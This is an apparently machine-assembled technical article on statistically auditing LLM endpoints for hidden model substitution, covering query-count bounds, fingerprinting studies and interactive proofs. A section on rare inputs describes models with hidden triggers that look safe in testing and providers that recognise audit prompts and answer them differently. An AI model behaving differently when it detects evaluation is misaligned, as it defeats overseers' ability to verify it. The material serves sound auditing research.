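With $\chi^2 = 1$ and 5% errors, no test can succeed with fewer than 81 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or 8,100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The averaging test needs about 13 times as many, so the constant in this lower bound is loose.

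The Chernoff information has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$. Its approximation for similar distributions, one eighth of the chi-squared divergence, becomes

$$C(P,Q_\varepsilon) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\chi^2(R\|P)}{8}$$

At $\chi^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.00125 nats per query, the same as for distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time. In the example where the claimed model never produces a tell and $q = 0.9$, it is 0.094 nats, 75 times as much.

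### From one scaling to the other

If the claimed model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, $\chi^2$ is finite for responses of limited length, so the number of queries must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ once the routing fraction $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It can still grow as $1/\varepsilon$ over the range of routing fractions that a verifier cares about.

The table assumes that the substitute gives a certain telltale response 90% of the time. It compares a claimed model that never gives that response with one that gives it once in 1,000 responses. The verifier counts the telltale responses and accepts a 5% chance of each type of error, a false alarm or a missed substitution.

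| Routing fraction | Queries if honest tells never occur | Queries if 0.1% of honest responses are tells |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 32 |
| 1% | 332 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | about 3,300 | about 19,000 |
| 0.01% | about 33,000 | about 1.4 million |

At a routing fraction of 10%, the substitute produces about 100 tells for every one from the honest model, so the honest model's tells hardly matter. At about 0.1%, the two models produce similar numbers of tells. Below that, the verifier is looking for a small increase over the rate of tells on honest endpoints.

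Zhang, Zhang and Qin describe the transition with a tail exponent $\kappa$. As the verifier raises the threshold, the honest tell rate $a$ falls, and they assume that the substitute's tell rate falls in proportion to $a^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is zero, the substitute keeps producing tells however rare the honest ones become. An audit of $m$ queries needs $a = \alpha/m$, so the substitute's tell rate is proportional to $m^{-\kappa}$. Putting this into the formula for $m$ gives

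$$m \propto \varepsilon^{-1/(1-\kappa)}$$

The number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for $\kappa = 0$ and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for $\kappa = \tfrac12$. It grows even faster for larger $\kappa$, but only because the verifier decides from a single tell. For these larger values, averaging over all responses would take fewer queries when the routing fraction is small.

For most pairs of different models, the measured exponent $\kappa$ was close to zero. Among pairs that were at least moderately easy to separate, 62 to 85% were consistent with $\kappa = 0$, depending on the prompt and the pool of models, and 2 to 9% had an exponent of 0.4 or more. In a separate experiment with a fixed false-alarm limit, a smaller Qwen3 model replaced Qwen3-8B on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests. The number of queries needed to detect this scaled as $\varepsilon$ to a power between −1.0 and −1.12. When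 the replacement was Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1, 256 queries weren't enough at any fraction tested.

A finite reference sample can't reveal the rarest tells, so Zhang, Zhang and Qin present the $1/\varepsilon$ scaling as a measurement over the fractions they tried. They don't claim that it continues as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

### An experiment with 17 models

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested partial substitution on 10,200 real responses, collected from 17 commercial and open models through the OpenRouter gateway. For each of the 272 possible pairings of a claimed model with a different substitute, they simulated audits of 80 queries, drawing each response from the substitute's collection with probability $\varepsilon$ and from the claimed model's otherwise.

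They set the threshold so that about 5% of the claimed model's responses would be tells, then measured the honest tell rate again on fresh responses. They flagged an audit if its tell rate was significantly higher than the honest rate at the 1% level. Since honest tells are fairly common at this threshold, the number of queries this test needs scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the test isn't evidence for the scaling that needs fewer queries.

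The table gives results for the 218 of 272 pairs in which the substitute's tell rate was at least 15 percentage points above the claimed model's.

| Routing fraction | Average share of audits flagged | Pairs flagged in at least 95% of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 31% |
| 30% | 85% | 64% |
| 50% | 96% | 87% |

Small fractions are hard to detect with 80 queries. If 5% of honest responses and 75% of the substitute's are tells, an honest audit contains 4 tells on average, give or take 2. When 5% of requests go to the substitute, the average rises to 6.8, a count an honest audit could easily reach by chance. When 30% do, it rises to 20.8.

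The power of 85% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is an average over the 218 easier pairs, and power varied widely from pair to pair. Only about half of all 272 pairs reached 95% power at that fraction. With half as many stored responses, power fell to 66%, whether or not the same data had been used to choose the pairs.

Some of the other 54 pairs were close relatives, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Gemma, or different sizes of Qwen3. In the rest, the claimed model's own responses weren't distinctive enough for another model's to stand out. That problem depends on which model the provider claims to serve, so a pair can fail in one direction and pass in the other. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the claimed models in 48 of the 54 failures.

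These models can be told apart. When one model answered every request, IRIS reached an AUC of 0.99 with eight responses on the same pool of 17. A single response from a close relative provides only weak evidence. That is enough when every response comes from the relative and the evidence accumulates, but not when most responses come from the claimed model.

The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%, but for one pair it was 56%. The highest rates came from 22 pairs whose fresh honest responses happened to contain no tells, so the test used zero as the honest tell rate. An exact binomial test with an upper confidence limit on that rate reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65% and the maximum to 39%, but it also reduced power at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ from 85% to 78%. Whether a budget planned from such small samples reaches its target power is a separate question.

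### Estimating the share

The verifier can also use the tell count to estimate how much traffic goes elsewhere. If $f$ is the fraction of responses that are tells, then on average $f = (1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon q$, so

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

For instance, if $a$ = 5%, $q$ = 75% and 26% of responses are tells, the estimate is 30%. In the simulations, true fractions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% gave average estimates of 11%, 20%, 30% and 50%. For individual pairs, the average estimate was typically off by about 4 percentage points. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraction 92 to 93% of the time.

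Estimating the routing fraction requires samples from the substitute, because the verifier has to know $q$. If the substitute is unknown, setting $q = 1$ gives a lower bound on the fraction, 22% in the example. Detection depends less on knowing the substitute. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin removed the substitute from the classifier's training data, power at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ was 78% instead of 85%.

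They also sent some live requests through OpenRouter and mixed in a substitute model at 30% themselves. All three audits with a known substitute detected the mixture, and they estimated the substitute's share at 26%, 30% and 43%. So a single audit of 80 queries can detect a substitution but still be far off in estimating its share.

### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

A provider could use the prompt to decide which model answers, instead of choosing at random. A single model can also behave differently on certain inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies the single-model case, with models that look safe except when the input contains a hidden trigger.

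Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If the evaluator draws inputs independently and always recognises unsafe behaviour when it appears, it misses the behaviour with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

This is the formula for a tell with $q = 1$, so $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ queries are enough. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, 2,996 queries give an evaluator a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, and 4,606 give a 99% chance. Srivastava states in a theorem that detection requires this many queries, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient. The exact minimum for 95% is 2,995, only one fewer.

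With random routing, the verifier can repeat one prompt, because each call has a new chance of reaching the substitute. If behaviour depends on a trigger in the input, repeating a prompt without that trigger reveals nothing, so the verifier has to vary the prompts.

Choosing those prompts based on earlier answers may not help either. Srivastava constructs a case in which the triggers are scattered so randomly that $m$ adaptive queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, a 95% chance of finding one takes at least 950 queries. Real triggers may have more structure, which an evaluator could exploit.

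The test inputs may also contain fewer triggers than the inputs the model meets in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. Let $d$ be the trigger's share of inputs in use, and $L$ the difference in average loss between inputs with and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least one of two models, one safe and one unsafe, the evaluator's estimate of the average loss in use will be wrong by an expected amount of at least

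$$\frac{dL}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With $d = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.046 after 1,000 queries and 0.006 after 3,000. If the test inputs never contain the trigger, it stays at 0.125 no matter how many queries the evaluator sends.

A provider that recognises audit prompts and answers them honestly creates the same situation. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that a simple text classifier recognised all 13 of their openly worded requests for random output and three of four disguised versions. An auditor could also place the request inside an ordinary task, but a provider that recognised the request's meaning could still treat it differently.

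### Checking a claim with the provider's help

A similar contrast between query counts of one over the gap and one over its square appears in interactive proofs, where a verifier checks a claim by questioning a party it doesn't trust. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies these proofs to claims about a model's average score, such as its accuracy on some distribution of inputs. The verifier has to accept claims whose error is within a small tolerance and reject those whose error exceeds a larger one. The gap $g$ is the difference between the two tolerances.

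In a simple version, the verifier draws on the order of $1/g^2$ inputs and sends them to the model's owner, who returns a score of 0 or 1 for each. The verifier checks that the average matches the claim, then evaluates a random selection of the inputs itself. If the owner has moved the sample's average by $g$, at least a share $g$ of the returned scores are false, so $k$ checks miss the deception with probability at most $(1-g)^k$. Catching it with 95% probability takes 29 checks for $g = 0.1$ and 299 for $g = 0.01$.

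A single false score exposes the owner, just as a single telltale response exposes a substitute, so the number of checks grows as $1/g$. The verifier can rely on one false score only because the owner has committed to an answer for each input. Whether the number of checks grows as $1/g$ or $1/g^2$ therefore depends on the owner's help, whereas under partial substitution it depends on how much the two models' responses overlap.

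The number of inputs the verifier needs scales more like the number of queries needed to detect a mixture. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the average score is well away from 0 and 1, the verifier needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh samples, however much it interacts with the owner. In that range, good and bad models both get some 0s and some 1s, so no single score can separate them. If the claim were that a model never fails, one failure would refute it, and distinguishing a failure rate of zero from a rate of $g$ would take only about $\ln(1/\delta)/g$ samples.

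These checks take more evaluations when the owner and the verifier can honestly disagree about scores. If they use different human raters, for example, a mismatch no longer proves deception. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol for scores that differ by at most $u$ on average, where $u$ is less than half of the gap $g$. The number of evaluations by the verifier grows as $g/(g-2u)^2$. When $u$ is 40% of $g$, this expression is 25 times as large as with no disagreement.

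## How well the exponential law predicts audits of real endpoints

The exponential law assumes that the calls are independent and that the verifier knows the rate. In a real audit, the verifier has to estimate the rate from data, with an imperfect score and without seeing how the endpoint routes calls. The most direct measurements come from IRIS, the audit that prompts a model for random digits or bits and scores the answers with a classifier. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested it on three sets of models. They ran the first set, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on their own machines. They queried the other two, a set of 17 commercial and open models and a library of 45, through the OpenRouter gateway.

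### How fast the errors fell

Accuracy in identifying the right Qwen3 model rose from 62% with one query to 95% with 48. For the 17 gateway models, using the prompt for eight random digits, it rose from 68% with one query to 98% with 32. For the library of 45 models, it was 90% with 16 queries. About 13 of those 45 put extra text around their answers, which could make them easy to recognise. But among the 32 models whose answers had similar lengths, accuracy with eight queries was still 83%, against 85% for all 45.

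Later queries remove a smaller share of the remaining error than early ones. In a rerun with the 17 models, the error was 31% after one query, 3.5% after eight and 1.5% after 32. Each query removed about 27% of the remaining error up to the eighth, but only about 3.5% after that. This is consistent with the exponential law because the curve averages over many pairs of models. The easy pairs soon stop contributing errors, and the remaining errors come from models that resemble each other. A classifier that consistently mistakes one model's style for another's could also flatten the curve, because more queries would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

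To measure detection instead of naming, Zhang, Zhang and Qin used the AUC, which they write as AUROC. Here it compares the average scores of $m$ responses from each model, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}(m) = \Pr(S_m^P < S_m^R) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S_m^P = S_m^R)$$

If the ranking error $1-\text{AUC}(m)$ falls exponentially, its logarithm falls along a straight line. On the prompt for an integer from 1 to 100, a straight line fitted the logarithms with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This is weaker evidence of an exponential than it seems, because an error of $1/(m+1)$, which isn't exponential, gives the same $R^2$ when its logarithm is fitted from one to eight queries. A better test is to predict the errors at numbers of queries that weren't used in the fit.

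### Predicting the number of queries from a pilot

IRIS makes this kind of prediction to decide how many queries to send. The pilot uses only labelled responses, so the verifier can finish it before contacting the suspect endpoint:

1. Collect responses from the claimed model and from each candidate substitute, and score them.
2. Form batches of one, two, three and four responses, and estimate $\text{AUC}(m)$ for each size.
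3. Fit the line $\ln(1-\text{AUC}(m)) \approx a - bm$.
4. Repeat the fit on different splits of the data. Use the variation between fits to choose a cautiously low slope $b_{\text{low}}$ and a cautiously high intercept $a_{\text{high}}$.
5. For a target ranking error $\delta$, solve for the number of queries and round up:

$$m = \frac{a_{\text{high}} + \ln(1/\delta)}{b_{\text{low}}}$$

6. Keep the largest $m$ over all the substitutes on the list, and choose the prompt for which this number is smallest.

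Extrapolating from the first few queries can underestimate how many are needed. For the coins with "heads" probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the exact ranking errors for one to four queries are 30%, 20%, 14.1% and 10.25%. A line fitted to their logarithms falls by 0.357 per query. Extending it gives 11 queries for an error of 1% and 24 for an error of 0.01%, but the true numbers are 13 and 32. The line is too steep because the error also contains a factor of roughly $1/\sqrt m$, which falls quickly over the first few queries and then levels off.

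Zhang, Zhang and Qin also found that their extrapolations were slightly optimistic. They compared 224 predictions with the errors measured at larger numbers of queries. The median absolute log-ratio was 0.19, so half of the predictions were within a factor of about 1.2. About a third were off by more than a factor of two. A factor of two is still a modest mistake in the number of queries, because at the coins' long-run rate, about three more queries halve the ranking error.

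Plans based on the cautious slope and intercept reached the easier target more often. For a target AUC of 0.95, the plans averaged 6.6 queries, and 88% of the Qwen3 pairs and prompts reached the target. For 0.99, they averaged 10 queries, and 72% reached it. The bounds used 90% confidence, but Zhang, Zhang and Qin say that this does not guarantee a 90% success rate.

The pilot was also compared with a fixed budget of the same average size, about nine queries. On the prompt for one random digit, 87% of 30 pairs reached an AUC of 0.99 with the pilot and 73% with the fixed budget, a difference of about four pairs. An allocation based on perfect knowledge of each pair would have brought 90% of pairs to that AUC. On the prompt for an integer from 1 to 100, the pilot led by only 80% to 77%, and on the eight-digit prompt, the two methods tied near 100%.

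This comparison tests only part of the budget formula, because using the pilot to rank the pairs by difficulty and move queries from easy pairs to hard ones can work even if the exponential prediction is wrong. A verifier who wants to cover every substitute on its list can't save queries this way, because the budget has to be large enough for the hardest one. The pilot can still help the verifier choose a prompt. Across 13 prompts, the fitted slope had a rank correlation of 0.82 with naming accuracy after eight queries.

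### Why the slope is not Chernoff information

The fitted slope describes a comparison between two batches, one from each model, so it involves $2m$ responses. A test with a fixed threshold makes a mistake when one batch average falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A ranking error requires the two averages to swap order, and the most likely way is often for both to move towards each other. If each reaches the threshold with probability about $e^{-mI}$, both do so with probability about $e^{-2mI}$.

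The paper's example uses scores of 0 or 1, with a 25% chance of a 1 under one model and 75% under the other. The ranking error falls exponentially at rate 0.288, while the score's Chernoff information is 0.144. For the 0.5 and 0.9 coins, the ranking exponent is 0.223 and the Chernoff information is 0.112. More generally, the long-run ranking exponent lies between one and two times $I_{\text{mean}}$, the exponent for comparing the average score with the best fixed threshold.

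The pilot's slope for those coins is even higher, at 0.357. A verifier who used it in the Chernoff formula would plan 11 queries for an average error of 1%, less than half of the 24 the test needs.

An AUC target also isn't a target for false alarms and misses. Suppose a threshold flags honest batches with probability $\alpha$ and misses the substitute with probability $\delta_{\text{miss}}$. Both mistakes happen in a pair of independent batches with probability $\alpha\,\delta_{\text{miss}}$, and the batches are then in the wrong order, so

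$$\delta_{\text{miss}} \le \frac{1-\text{AUC}(m)}{\alpha}$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate, an AUC of 0.99 guarantees only that the miss probability is at most 20%, and the true value may be much lower. For example, with 13 coin flips the AUC is 0.991, and flagging at ten or more heads gives 4.6% false alarms and 3.4% misses.

### Planned and realised power

Plans for partial substitution fell further short. For these, IRIS estimates how often each model produces a tell, a response that looks unusual for the claimed model, and calculates the number of queries from the binomial distribution instead of the slope. Zhang, Zhang and Qin planned audits of the 17 gateway models with a 5% false-alarm limit and 90% power against a substitute that answers 30% of requests. Plans were feasible for 258 of the 272 pairs and needed 112 queries on average.

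The average power was 73%, and only 17.8% of the feasible pairs, or about 46, reached the planned 90%. The false alarm rate averaged 1.3%, but it exceeded the 5% limit for a tenth of the pairs and reached 47.5% for one.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the shortfall to calibration on only about 33 responses per pair. If 5% of a model's honest responses are tells, a sample of 33 will contain none 18% of the time and four or more 8% of the time. IRIS also tries four thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest budget, which favours thresholds whose estimates happen to be too good. In a version of the test with 20% substitution, correcting for this choice cut the highest false-alarm rate to 3.2% but raised the average budget from 151 queries to 223.

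Like the calibration, the simulated audits draw on a small sample. The gateway data contain 100 responses per model and prompt, and splitting them three ways leaves only about 33 for the audits. An audit of 112 queries has to reuse many of those responses. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from unrepresentative audit data, and even a plan based on the models' true rates could appear to fail. Running the same plans with several hundred responses in each part would show how much of the shortfall remains.

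*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes an even sharper drop with a different method, which compares the prompt-token counts that endpoints report to judge whether two models belong to the same family. The test worked perfectly on the development data. With the thresholds frozen, it reached a result for only half of the new cases, and its sensitivity among the eligible pairs was 50%. The paper recommends fixing thresholds in advance and keeping an untouched test set, which would also make claims about planned power easier to trust.

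### Stored responses and live calls

Zhang, Zhang and Qin first collected responses, then assembled simulated audits from the stored sets. A batch of eight "queries" is therefore eight responses from one of these sets, not eight consecutive calls to an endpoint under test.

This builds independence into the results. Suppose a gateway had sent the first 50 calls to one server and the next 50 to another. A random draw from the 100 stored responses would mix the two, and the error would fall smoothly as $m$ grew, even though eight consecutive live calls would all have reached the same server. If all 100 calls had gone to one unusual server, the stored responses would include none from the others. The decay curves therefore show that the models' stored responses differ and that averaging their scores separates them, but not that live calls are independent.

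To test that, a verifier could check whether batches of consecutive responses cause more mistakes than batches of the same size drawn at random.

The live mixtures that Zhang, Zhang and Qin sent through OpenRouter come closer to a real audit. Besides the three with known substitutes, they ran one honest stream, which passed, and one with Qwen-2.5-72B, which the classifier had not been trained on. The Qwen stream was borderline after 80 queries, and they flagged it after 240. But they chose the routing themselves, and five audits are too few to measure how the error falls as queries increase.

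### A study of 165 models

Other researchers also identify models by their attempts at randomness. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses fixed-length integer sequences, while the largest comparison for this question, Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), uses single words. Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip. Ten tasks in four languages made 40 prompts, and most models answered each one 30 times. The responses, about 326,000 in all, cost $34.44 to collect.

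For each prompt, Bruckner measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of answers, which is the average KL divergence from each set's distribution to an equal mixture of both. It ranges from 0 to 1 in bits. He accepted the claimed identity if the divergence, averaged over the prompts, was below a threshold. To test this rule, he split each model's answers into two halves and compared each half with the other half from the same model and with halves from the other 164 models.

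The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. It fell as Bruckner used more prompts, with about 15 answers to each:

| Prompts | Approximate queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the drop in error came in the first 120 queries. If the error had kept falling at the rate it did between 15 and 120 queries, it would have been about 0.3% at 600. The slowdown doesn't contradict the exponential law, which describes one pair of models and a test suited to that pair, whereas Bruckner uses one threshold for all 165 models. As the number of prompts grows, the average distance for each pair settles near its own limit. If two different models have a limit below the common threshold, more prompts of the same kind won't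 separate them.

This slowly flattening curve is probably a better guide than the single-pair law for an auditor who has to apply one rule to a large market, but it still somewhat understates the difficulty. Bruckner assigned answers from the same collection alternately to the two halves, so changes over time and differences between servers affected both halves about equally. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC for verifying a model fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

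Bruckner also looked for cached answers. In 13.4% of requests, the provider reported reusing stored work on the prompt, which saves computation, but the model still generates a new answer. Stored answers would have been identical and unusually fast. Of 2,040 cases in which a model always gave the same answer to a prompt, 14 took less than half the model's median time, and none was close to instant. Cached answers are therefore unlikely to be a problem in his data, but this doesn't rule out sticky routing.

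### What a detected difference means

Zhang, Zhang and Qin also compared providers that claim to serve the same model. They collected 1,906 live responses from Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek's chat model and Mistral Nemo, using OpenRouter to select the provider. A classifier could tell the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They reported the better of two prompts for each pair, but at a 5% significance level, this choice would produce only one or two false differences if all 15 pairs were identical.

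Numerical precision may explain some of the differences. DeepInfra advertised a 4-bit copy of the DeepSeek model and Novita an 8-bit copy, and the AUC between them was 0.97 from a single response. But DeepInfra and DekaLLM both advertised 8-bit copies of Mistral Nemo, and their AUC was 1.00. The classifier failed to separate only one pair, two 16-bit copies of Llama. Without a trusted reference, a difference between two providers doesn't show which one, if either, has departed from the original.

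Bruckner's results make the differences look less alarming. He compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. Their median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model comparisons. That threshold is much lower than the typical distance between different models, so it doesn't support Bruckner's description of all ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The most extreme pair, Llama-3.2-3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, does differ that much, with a distance of 0.716.

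The same weights can produce different distributions for ordinary technical reasons. Price and colleagues found that two attention routines gave repeatable probabilities when a request ran alone, but varied when the server processed it in a batch with other requests. Changing the batching conditions also produced a measurable difference between distributions. Gao and colleagues tested a small deliberate change by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples. After one pass through the data, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

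The choice of reference matters for the same reason. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared their local copy of Qwen3-8B with the gateway's version, one eight-digit response distinguished them with an AUC of 0.95, and eight responses separated them almost perfectly on every prompt they compared. They attribute this to the local copy being quantized and sampling only from the most likely tokens. A verifier who used that copy as the reference would flag the gateway even if it was running the full model as released.

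They also measured how often an 80-query audit flags other kinds of change. IRIS reports a lower bound on the share of requests that went to a substitute, and here every response came from the changed version:

| What changed | Audits flagged | Average reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1% |
| Slightly different temperature | 8% | 4% |
| Temperature raised to 1.5 or 2 | 30% | 11% |
| Temperature set to 0 | 60% | 30% |
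| Reasoning effort | 61% | 14% |
| Different base model | 78% | 53% |

A change in reasoning effort triggered a flag almost as often as a different model did. The reported share distinguishes these two cases better because it measures the size of the difference, while a flag shows only that the difference was too large to be chance.

Extra queries make this problem worse, because the verifier becomes more certain of a harmless difference at the rate the exponential law describes. To avoid this, the verifier can collect references from several trusted deployments and flag an endpoint only if it differs more from the references than they differ from one another.

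Even a very small distance can't prove which weights an endpoint is running. Bruckner found that Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company markets as its own model, was 0.141 from the open-weight Qwen3-235B, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. He presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Fingerprints can also miss a known relationship. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's. Bruckner explains that heavy training after the original release can overwrite the habits that the test relies on.
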